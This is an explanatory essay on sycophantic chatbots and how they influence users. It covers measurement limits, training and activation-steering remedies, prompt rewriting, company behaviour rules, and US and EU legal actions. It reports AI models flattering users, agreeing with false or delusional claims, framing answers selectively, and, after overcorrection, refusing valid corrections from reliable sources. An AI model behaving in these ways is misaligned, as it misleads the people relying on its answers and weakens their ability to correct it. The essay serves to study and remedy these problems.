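Multiplying a small laboratory effect by the number of users does not reliably show how much a product influences them. If a summary moves its readers by a tenth of a point in an experiment, the calculation for a billion users gives 100 million points. But the experiment measured people whom researchers had paid to read the summary, minutes after they read it, and compared it with one particular alternative.

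The average effect on all users also depends on how many of them ask about the topic, how closely they read and how long the effect lasts. Suppose 2% ask, half of those read as attentively as the paid participants, and a quarter of the effect remains after a month. The average shift is then 0.10 × 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.00025 points. If 10% ask, all of them read attentively and half of the effect remains, the shift is 0.005 points, 20 times as much. Nobody has measured these quantities for a deployed chatbot, so both figures are guesses.

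People who use a chatbot every day might receive the same tilt on many topics. The effects might add up, or users might learn to discount them. The effect also depends on what a user would otherwise have read. A default summary that leans slightly to the left of Wikipedia could still pull someone towards the centre if the alternative was a strongly partisan website.

Multiplying an estimated effect by the number of users also multiplies its uncertainty. With about 480 people per group, as in Shu and colleagues' experiment, an estimate of 0.14 has a margin of error of roughly 0.13. The true effect could be close to zero or nearly twice the estimate, so the total influence across a billion people could be negligible or large.

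Small effects can still matter. If a default biases every answer in the same direction, the errors it causes don't cancel out across users as random mistakes would. This is a reason to run larger and longer tests in the product itself.

### What outside researchers can obtain

Outsiders generally can't see users' conversations with deployed chatbots. One substitute is WildChat, a public collection of 1 million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its users got free access to OpenAI's models in return for sharing their chats. Sheahan and Carroll had five newer models rewrite the final reply in about 100,000 of these conversations, then compared the rates of bad behaviour in those replies with the rates in ChatGPT. For the three newest models, the WildChat rates predicted the ChatGPT rates to within a factor of about three on average.

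That is impressive for data two or three years old, but it would be too imprecise to confirm that a new model had halved its rate of sycophancy. They also did not check for sycophancy. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had only one or two user messages, while nearly all of the sycophancy failures in the FIGS benchmark came after the first reply. Only OpenAI could make the comparison, because it required the private data.

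Browsing records are easier to get. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) used a month of records from 900 Americans to measure how often people click on the sources cited in AI Overviews. Researchers can also collect and check a product's answers themselves. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) did this to assess the quality of the overviews' sources and how faithfully the overviews represent them. Neither method measures what readers came to believe.

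Users' own accounts provide some information that logs don't. For *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Some users had tested the chatbot by proposing deliberately bad business ideas or pretending to be somebody else, an informal version of the paired-prompt test. Others valued the affirmation, particularly people dealing with trauma or isolation. These posts can't be used to estimate how common sycophancy is, because the researchers searched for words related to it and people who never noticed it wouldn't have posted about it.

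Companies sometimes search their logs for signs of problems that outsiders couldn't see. OpenAI has used AI judges to find conversations in which a user's mood worsened, on the theory that the model may have done something wrong. This method is suited to finding errors that annoy people, but it could miss flattery that pleases them.

Browser extensions give outside researchers the most control, because they can change a chatbot's page without the company's permission. An extension could hide the suggested questions, or a button offering to write a resignation letter, from a randomly chosen half of the volunteers. The model, its system prompt and its stored memories are on the company's servers, so researchers would need the company's cooperation to randomise those.

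## How companies and regulators try to limit unwanted influence

Companies can change parts of a chatbot that outsiders can't, and several such changes make models less sycophantic on tests. But a model can also do well on many of these tests by disregarding what users say, even when they are right. Evaluating a remedy therefore requires measuring both how often the model gives in without good reason and how often it still changes its answer when it should.

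### Training a model to keep its answer

An early remedy was to fine-tune models on artificial examples. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, attached the opinions of invented users to statements known to be true or false. They trained models to give the correct answer whatever the user thought, and the models became less sycophantic on new prompts. The invented users' opinions were unrelated to the truth, so the models could safely learn to disregard them, but real users' opinions often carry information.

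*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models trained to resist pressure still accept evidence. Each model first answered a question alone. If the answer was correct, the user then suggested a wrong one and asked "Are you sure?" If the answer was wrong, the model received a reference note supporting the correct one. The yielding rate is the share of correct answers that the model abandons, and the updating rate is the share of wrong answers that it corrects.

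Before any extra training, three small open models abandoned between 50% and 74% of their correct answers when a user disagreed without offering evidence, and a fourth, Qwen3-8B, abandoned 17%. When given a note containing evidence, the four models corrected between 54% and 64% of their wrong answers, but only 40% to 56% when the user presented the same note as a personal opinion, beginning "I think".

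The researchers then used direct preference optimisation. One set of preferred and rejected answers taught the model to resist pressure, and a combined set also taught it to accept evidence. The table shows how the rates changed for Llama 3.1 8B, in percentage points.

| Subject | Yielding, resistance only | Updating, resistance only | Yielding, combined training | Updating, combined training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
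| Common misconceptions | −26.6 | +0.1 | −20.8 | +11.9 |
| Obscure facts | −41.9 | +9.6 | −46.9 | +13.5 |
| Fact-checking | −32.9 | −53.7 | −26.4 | +0.9 |
| Mathematics | −25.9 | −18.3 | +11.1 | +7.3 |

On fact-checking, resistance training lowered the updating rate more than the yielding rate, so it did more harm than good. The combined training repaired that damage, but on mathematics it made the model yield more often than before. Across the four models and four subjects, combined training failed to improve both behaviours in seven of 16 cases. Fine-tuning on the preferred answers alone, which is closer to Wei and colleagues' method, also produced trade-offs.

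Qwen3-8B was already fairly resistant to pressure, and resistance training made it yield more on all four subjects. Training that helps a very sycophantic model can evidently make a firmer one more sycophantic, so a developer would have to test it again on each new model. All four models had at most 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may respond differently.

### Changing the model's internal activations

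Steering, which separated agreement from praise in earlier experiments, needs no retraining because it only subtracts a direction from the model's activations. Ma and colleagues found that the direction for yielding to pressure partly overlaps with the direction for accepting evidence. The two behaviours also depend on many of the same neurons and attention heads, which carry information between parts of the text.

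A partial solution is to remove what the directions for yielding and accepting evidence share before steering. In a simplified two-dimensional example, suppose accepting evidence corresponds to (1, 0) and yielding to (3, 4). Subtracting (3, 4) from the activations would weaken both behaviours. Removing the part of (3, 4) that lies along (1, 0) leaves (0, 4), which researchers can subtract without moving the model along the direction for accepting evidence. When Ma and colleagues tried this on common misconceptions, steering became modestly more selective, though the gain depended on the model.

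This seems to conflict with the earlier finding by Vennemeyer and colleagues that sycophantic agreement and genuine agreement have separate directions, but that finding concerns a different ability. A model can genuinely agree with a user because it already had the same answer, while accepting a correction requires it to abandon an answer it had treated as correct. Accepting a correction may well rely on more of the same mechanisms as sycophantic agreement.

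In CHAI's *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024), Papadatos and Freedman use a linear probe, a simple classifier that detects a feature in a network's activations, to find signs of sycophancy inside the reward model. The developer lowers the reward when the probe detects them. This method targets behaviour that ordinary training on human preferences does not discourage enough.

*A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) describes an attempt to correct sycophancy by changing individual neurons. Among other things, it tests whether the model shifts its position towards the user's, favours an idea because it is the user's, or accepts delusional statements. A model that had simply become stubborn could do well on all of these tests, so good scores would not show that it still accepts corrections.

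A more selective approach may be to change what the model assumes about the user. *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy* (2026) had models state what they assumed the user wanted. Models more often assumed that the person wanted emotional support, belonging or companionship on prompts designed to elicit social sycophancy, and these assumptions correlated with sycophantic replies. If the hospital worker asks what to consider about a job offer and the model assumes she wants reassurance, correcting that assumption could improve the answer without making the model colder towards someone who does want comfort.

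### Restating a claim as a question

The easiest remedy changes only the model's input. *Ask Don't Tell*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, summarises experiments by Dubois and colleagues (February 2026) with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They wrote yes-or-no questions about hobbies, relationships, mental health and medicine, then turned each into ten statements of the same claim, some plain and others beginning with phrases such as "I believe" or "I am convinced".

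Two other language models graded the replies. Replies to questions showed almost no sycophancy, while replies to statements scored 24 percentage points higher on the graders' scale. Replies were more sycophantic the more certain the user sounded, and when the prompt used "I believe" rather than "the user believes".

The researchers used this to build two versions of a remedy. In one, a separate model rewrites the user's statement as a question and passes only the question to the model that answers. In the other, simpler version, a single model rewrites the statement and then answers it. Both reduced sycophancy much more than telling a model not to be sycophantic did, and the two-model version worked best. An operator could add the simpler version to a system prompt in one line.

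Rewriting hides the user's leaning, which reduces *s* in the earlier formula but doesn't change *b*, the tilt that every user gets. The rewritten question can also stay narrow. For example, "I'm sure nuclear energy is dangerous" becomes "Is nuclear energy dangerous?" rather than a question about the full range of its effects. A user's confidence is also sometimes useful evidence. If an electrician writes that she is certain a circuit is dead because she has just tested it, the rewritten question should mention the test even if it drops her certainty.

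Dubois and colleagues used artificial messages, single replies and topics without a clear factual answer, so it is unknown how well rewriting works in a long argument with a persistent user. Results for other social situations are less encouraging. On the ELEPHANT benchmark, Cheng and colleagues had mixed success with preference training, models tuned for truthfulness and prompts rewritten in the third person. They leave open when developers should apply these remedies, because users sometimes want the affirmation.

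### When a model stops listening

The strongest evidence that overcorrection affects recent models comes from *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026). The researchers added a suggested answer to multiple-choice questions and varied who had suggested it. In one comparison, half of the suggestions were wrong and contradicted a correct answer, while the other half were right and contradicted a wrong one.

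Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. But when the suggestion came from a source described as trustworthy, such as a textbook, an expert or a tool, Opus 5 still adopted it only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5. Much of Opus 5's resistance to users was therefore a general tendency to resist suggestions that contradicted it, whatever their source.

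Some of that firmness may be justified. If a model and a source are each right 90% of the time on questions with two possible answers, then when they disagree, each answer has a 50% chance of being correct, and the model can reasonably keep its own. Because models may differ in how strongly they hold their answers, Shapira and colleagues also compared each model with and without a remedy. Even system prompts that mentioned only the user made models less willing to accept a reliable source. The declines in deference to the user and to the source were closely correlated, at 0.87 for the recent commercial models and 0.90 for two older open ones.

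The researchers also zeroed a small number of weights that supported sycophancy in the open models. The models kept most of their other abilities but became worse at accepting several kinds of new information, including corrections from reliable sources. This is better evidence of a shared mechanism than the correlation, because the researchers had picked the weights only for their role in sycophancy.

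In another experiment, models followed a user's false belief about as often when they were told that only a private grader would see the answer as when the user would see it. If they were flattering the user, they should have done this less when the user couldn't see the answer. So on factual questions, the problem to fix may be more that models give unsupported claims too much weight than that they try to please anyone. Training on approval could still have created that habit. The experiment provides little evidence about praise or emotional advice, where there is no correct option to choose.

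Some remedies seem to have smaller side effects than others. *Unlearning Sycophancy Improves Machine Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that made two open models less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer. The models still followed correct suggestions almost as often as before (92.8%, down from 92.9%, for one and 95.6%, down from 95.8%, for the other), and their accuracy without any suggestion rose slightly. This is encouraging, but these rates include questions the models could already answer. The test by Ma and colleagues is harder because it counts only cases where the model started out wrong.

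A model can also withhold support that a user deserves. This happened more often in the FIGS tests when the system prompt put accuracy first. Li and colleagues count warmth as sycophantic only when it replaces a correction or an independent judgement, as when a model praises a plan instead of naming its flaw, or hedges until the user can't tell the plan has one. By that test, a reply that congratulates the hospital worker and then explains what she would lose from her pension needs no change.

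### Why some default is unavoidable

Even a model with no sycophancy has to put something first in its answer. If the reply about the job offer contains four considerations, there are 24 possible orders, and the reply has to use one of them. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein made this argument about cafeterias long before chatbots. Some food has to come first in the line, and people take more of what they see first, so the manager can choose a good or bad arrangement but can't avoid influencing what people take.

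A company could try to avoid influencing users through default settings by making them choose the settings themselves. This would work for a few settings, such as tone, which users could choose when they open an account, but the company would still have to decide which tones to offer and how to describe them. Few users would answer questions about the order of facts before every reply. Randomizing the order would keep it from influencing millions of users in the same direction, but some would then read the most important fact last.

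The argument covers only features that must take some value, such as the order, length and tone of an answer, though companies might find it convenient to forget this limit. Sponsored questions, requests for a thumbs-up and the button offering to write a resignation letter can all be left out, so the company has to justify adding them.

Unavoidable influences are not all equally acceptable. Every company has to choose where in an answer to mention the pension. One that puts it first because it matters most can give the hospital worker a reason that relates to her, unlike one that puts it last because cheerful answers bring people back.

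### Testing three standards on one reply

Suppose a company gives its chatbot an upbeat default style because users rated that style highly. As a result, the chatbot's answer to the hospital worker doesn't mention her pension until the fourth paragraph, and then only in half a sentence. There are at least three ways to judge whether this default is acceptable.

Under a disclosure standard, the company would have to tell the user about the style of the reply, perhaps with a line under it. This is easy and honest, but she would learn only that the answer might be tilted, not that the missing consideration is her pension. General warnings failed to reduce the influence of slanted autocomplete. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026), which simulated long conversations, similarly predicts that awareness campaigns will reduce the problem but probably not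 eliminate it. A more specific notice, such as "this answer barely covers your pension", would help her a lot, but a company able to write that notice could improve the answer instead.

The second standard is that users can easily change the setting. A default passes if the menu offers a candid style one click away. This protects users who already know what they want to change, but others have no reason to open the menu, because the reply looks complete. Few free ChatGPT users chose a reasoning model when they had to select it from a menu.

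The third standard is whether she would endorse the influence if she understood it. If she saw both versions of the reply, one with the pension first, and learned that the company chose the other for its ratings, she would probably object. But if she had already spent a month comparing pensions and wanted encouragement to go ahead, she might prefer the upbeat reply, and the same default would then be acceptable for her.

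This standard best captures what is wrong with the reply, but it is the hardest to apply. High ratings don't show that a reply meets it, because people give them without seeing the alternative. Conlon and Schwardmann found that participants did not prefer a more sycophantic chatbot, which suggests that many wouldn't endorse extra flattery. But participants judged conversations they had just had, without an explanation of how those conversations might have swayed them. Asking people after they have acted on the advice is also unreliable, because someone who has resigned has a motive to approve of the advice that encouraged her.

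A company could instead ask a random sample of people who face similar decisions but have not yet seen either reply. If 80% preferred the pension first, that would be a good default, and the other 20% would need an easy way to change it. If the company published both versions and the results, outsiders could check its choice. Disclosure and an easy way to change the default are more useful as support for a defensible default than as substitutes for one.

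### What companies have written into their own rules

OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how the company's models should behave, and its 2025 editions include a section against sycophancy. Under that section, the factual part of an answer should not depend on how the user words the question, and the model may sympathise with a user's view but should not change its own position merely to agree. These two rules are close to a written version of the paired-prompt test. When a user asks for feedback, the model should act as a "firm sounding board".

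A separate section forbids a model from steering users to pursue its own agenda. OpenAI's examples of steering include psychological manipulation, hiding relevant facts and selective emphasis, so the rule covers framing as well as lies. But a bias that came from thumbs-up ratings isn't clearly anyone's agenda, and a model without an agenda could still give the hospital worker a one-sided reply.

In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic also rejects sycophancy and flattery, and tells Claude not to optimise for engagement or reliance. It counts deliberately creating a false impression through selective framing as deception. Its test for manipulation is close to the disclosure standard. If Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable revealing, something has probably gone wrong. Anthropic judges reliance by the endorsement standard, which is whether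 the person would approve of it on reflection. It also wants Claude to protect users' independence of thought by offering balanced perspectives and being wary of promoting its own views.

The test of whether a model would be comfortable disclosing its influence is weak when the influence is accidental, because the model won't be uncomfortable about a bias it hasn't detected. In such cases, Anthropic's measurements of real conversations and its retraining on relationship advice matter more than the wording of the rule.

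Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, from September 2026, instead emphasizes human control. It ranks control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). Models must accept shutdown, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. A model could meet these requirements and still give the hospital worker the answer she hopes for. But flattery also matters for control, because people who decide whether to stop a model rely partly on its answers. Microsoft had not used the draft in training when it published it, and plans a revised version to guide development from 2027.

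These documents state aims, and a company can publish good aims without meeting them. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models still failed many of the difficult sycophancy scenarios in FIGS.

### The American lawsuits and the federal inquiry

Eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida did so in June. Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) reports that they mainly accuse OpenAI of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. The complaints allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and helped with or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on policies for the whole industry. It also faces more than a dozen private suits over alleged harms.

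The claim about delusions is the most closely related to sycophancy, because a chatbot can encourage a delusion by agreeing with it. But the states' case depends largely on the difference between what OpenAI told the public and how its product behaved. A company that promised less could be harder to sue on that ground, even if its chatbot were just as agreeable.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, has also opened an inquiry. In mid-October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible violations, and it reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and people at other AI companies received similar demands, according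 to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). Anthropic has said the inquiry could bring significant costs and force it to change how it designs its models.

The commission is relying on its existing power over unfair or deceptive practices, which have different legal tests. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. Omissions can be deceptive, so true statements are not a complete defence. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by the practice's benefits.

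How easily users can change a default matters legally under the unfairness test. A company could argue that anyone who disliked the upbeat style could have switched it off. The commission could reply that people can't reasonably avoid an influence they can't notice, and cite the experiments in which participants called slanted suggestions balanced. It isn't obvious which argument would win, and the test would still require the hospital worker to have suffered a substantial injury.

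### What the European ban would require someone to prove

The European Union's AI Act has a ban aimed directly at manipulation, which has applied since February 2025. The largest fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. To show that a default broke Article 5(1)(a), a regulator would have to establish each of these points:

- The system used subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
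- The aim or the effect was to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- As a result, people made a decision that they would not otherwise have made.
- The decision caused significant harm to someone, or was reasonably likely to.

The word "purposefully" is probably the biggest obstacle to applying the ban to an ordinary default. The act's preamble says that a company need not have intended the harm, and the ban covers effects as well as aims, but the technique must still be subliminal, manipulative or deceptive. If a developer rewarded approval and got an agreeable model as a by-product, its lawyers would argue that it had used no such technique. That argument would be weaker if the company's own tests had revealed the problem and it had released the model anyway, and weaker still if staff had chosen the resignation-letter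 button because it got people to act before they had second thoughts.

Proving that the default changed a decision would take an experiment. Suppose 33% of users who receive the upbeat reply resign within three months, compared with 30% of similar users who read about the pension first. The difference would show that the default changed the decisions of about three in every hundred users, but not which ones. This group-level evidence might be enough, since the ban also protects groups of people. Detecting such a difference reliably would take about 3,800 users for each version, all facing the same kind of choice, and few outside researchers could recruit that many.

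The regulator would then have to show that moving the pension to the fourth paragraph had *appreciably* impaired people's ability to decide, even though the reply still mentioned it. Finally, it would need evidence that those who resigned because of the default were likely to suffer significant harm, which could take years to show in the value of their stock options and pensions. It would be much easier to prove a case against a chatbot that talked a vulnerable person into stopping necessary medication than against one that made a risky job sound slightly too attractive.
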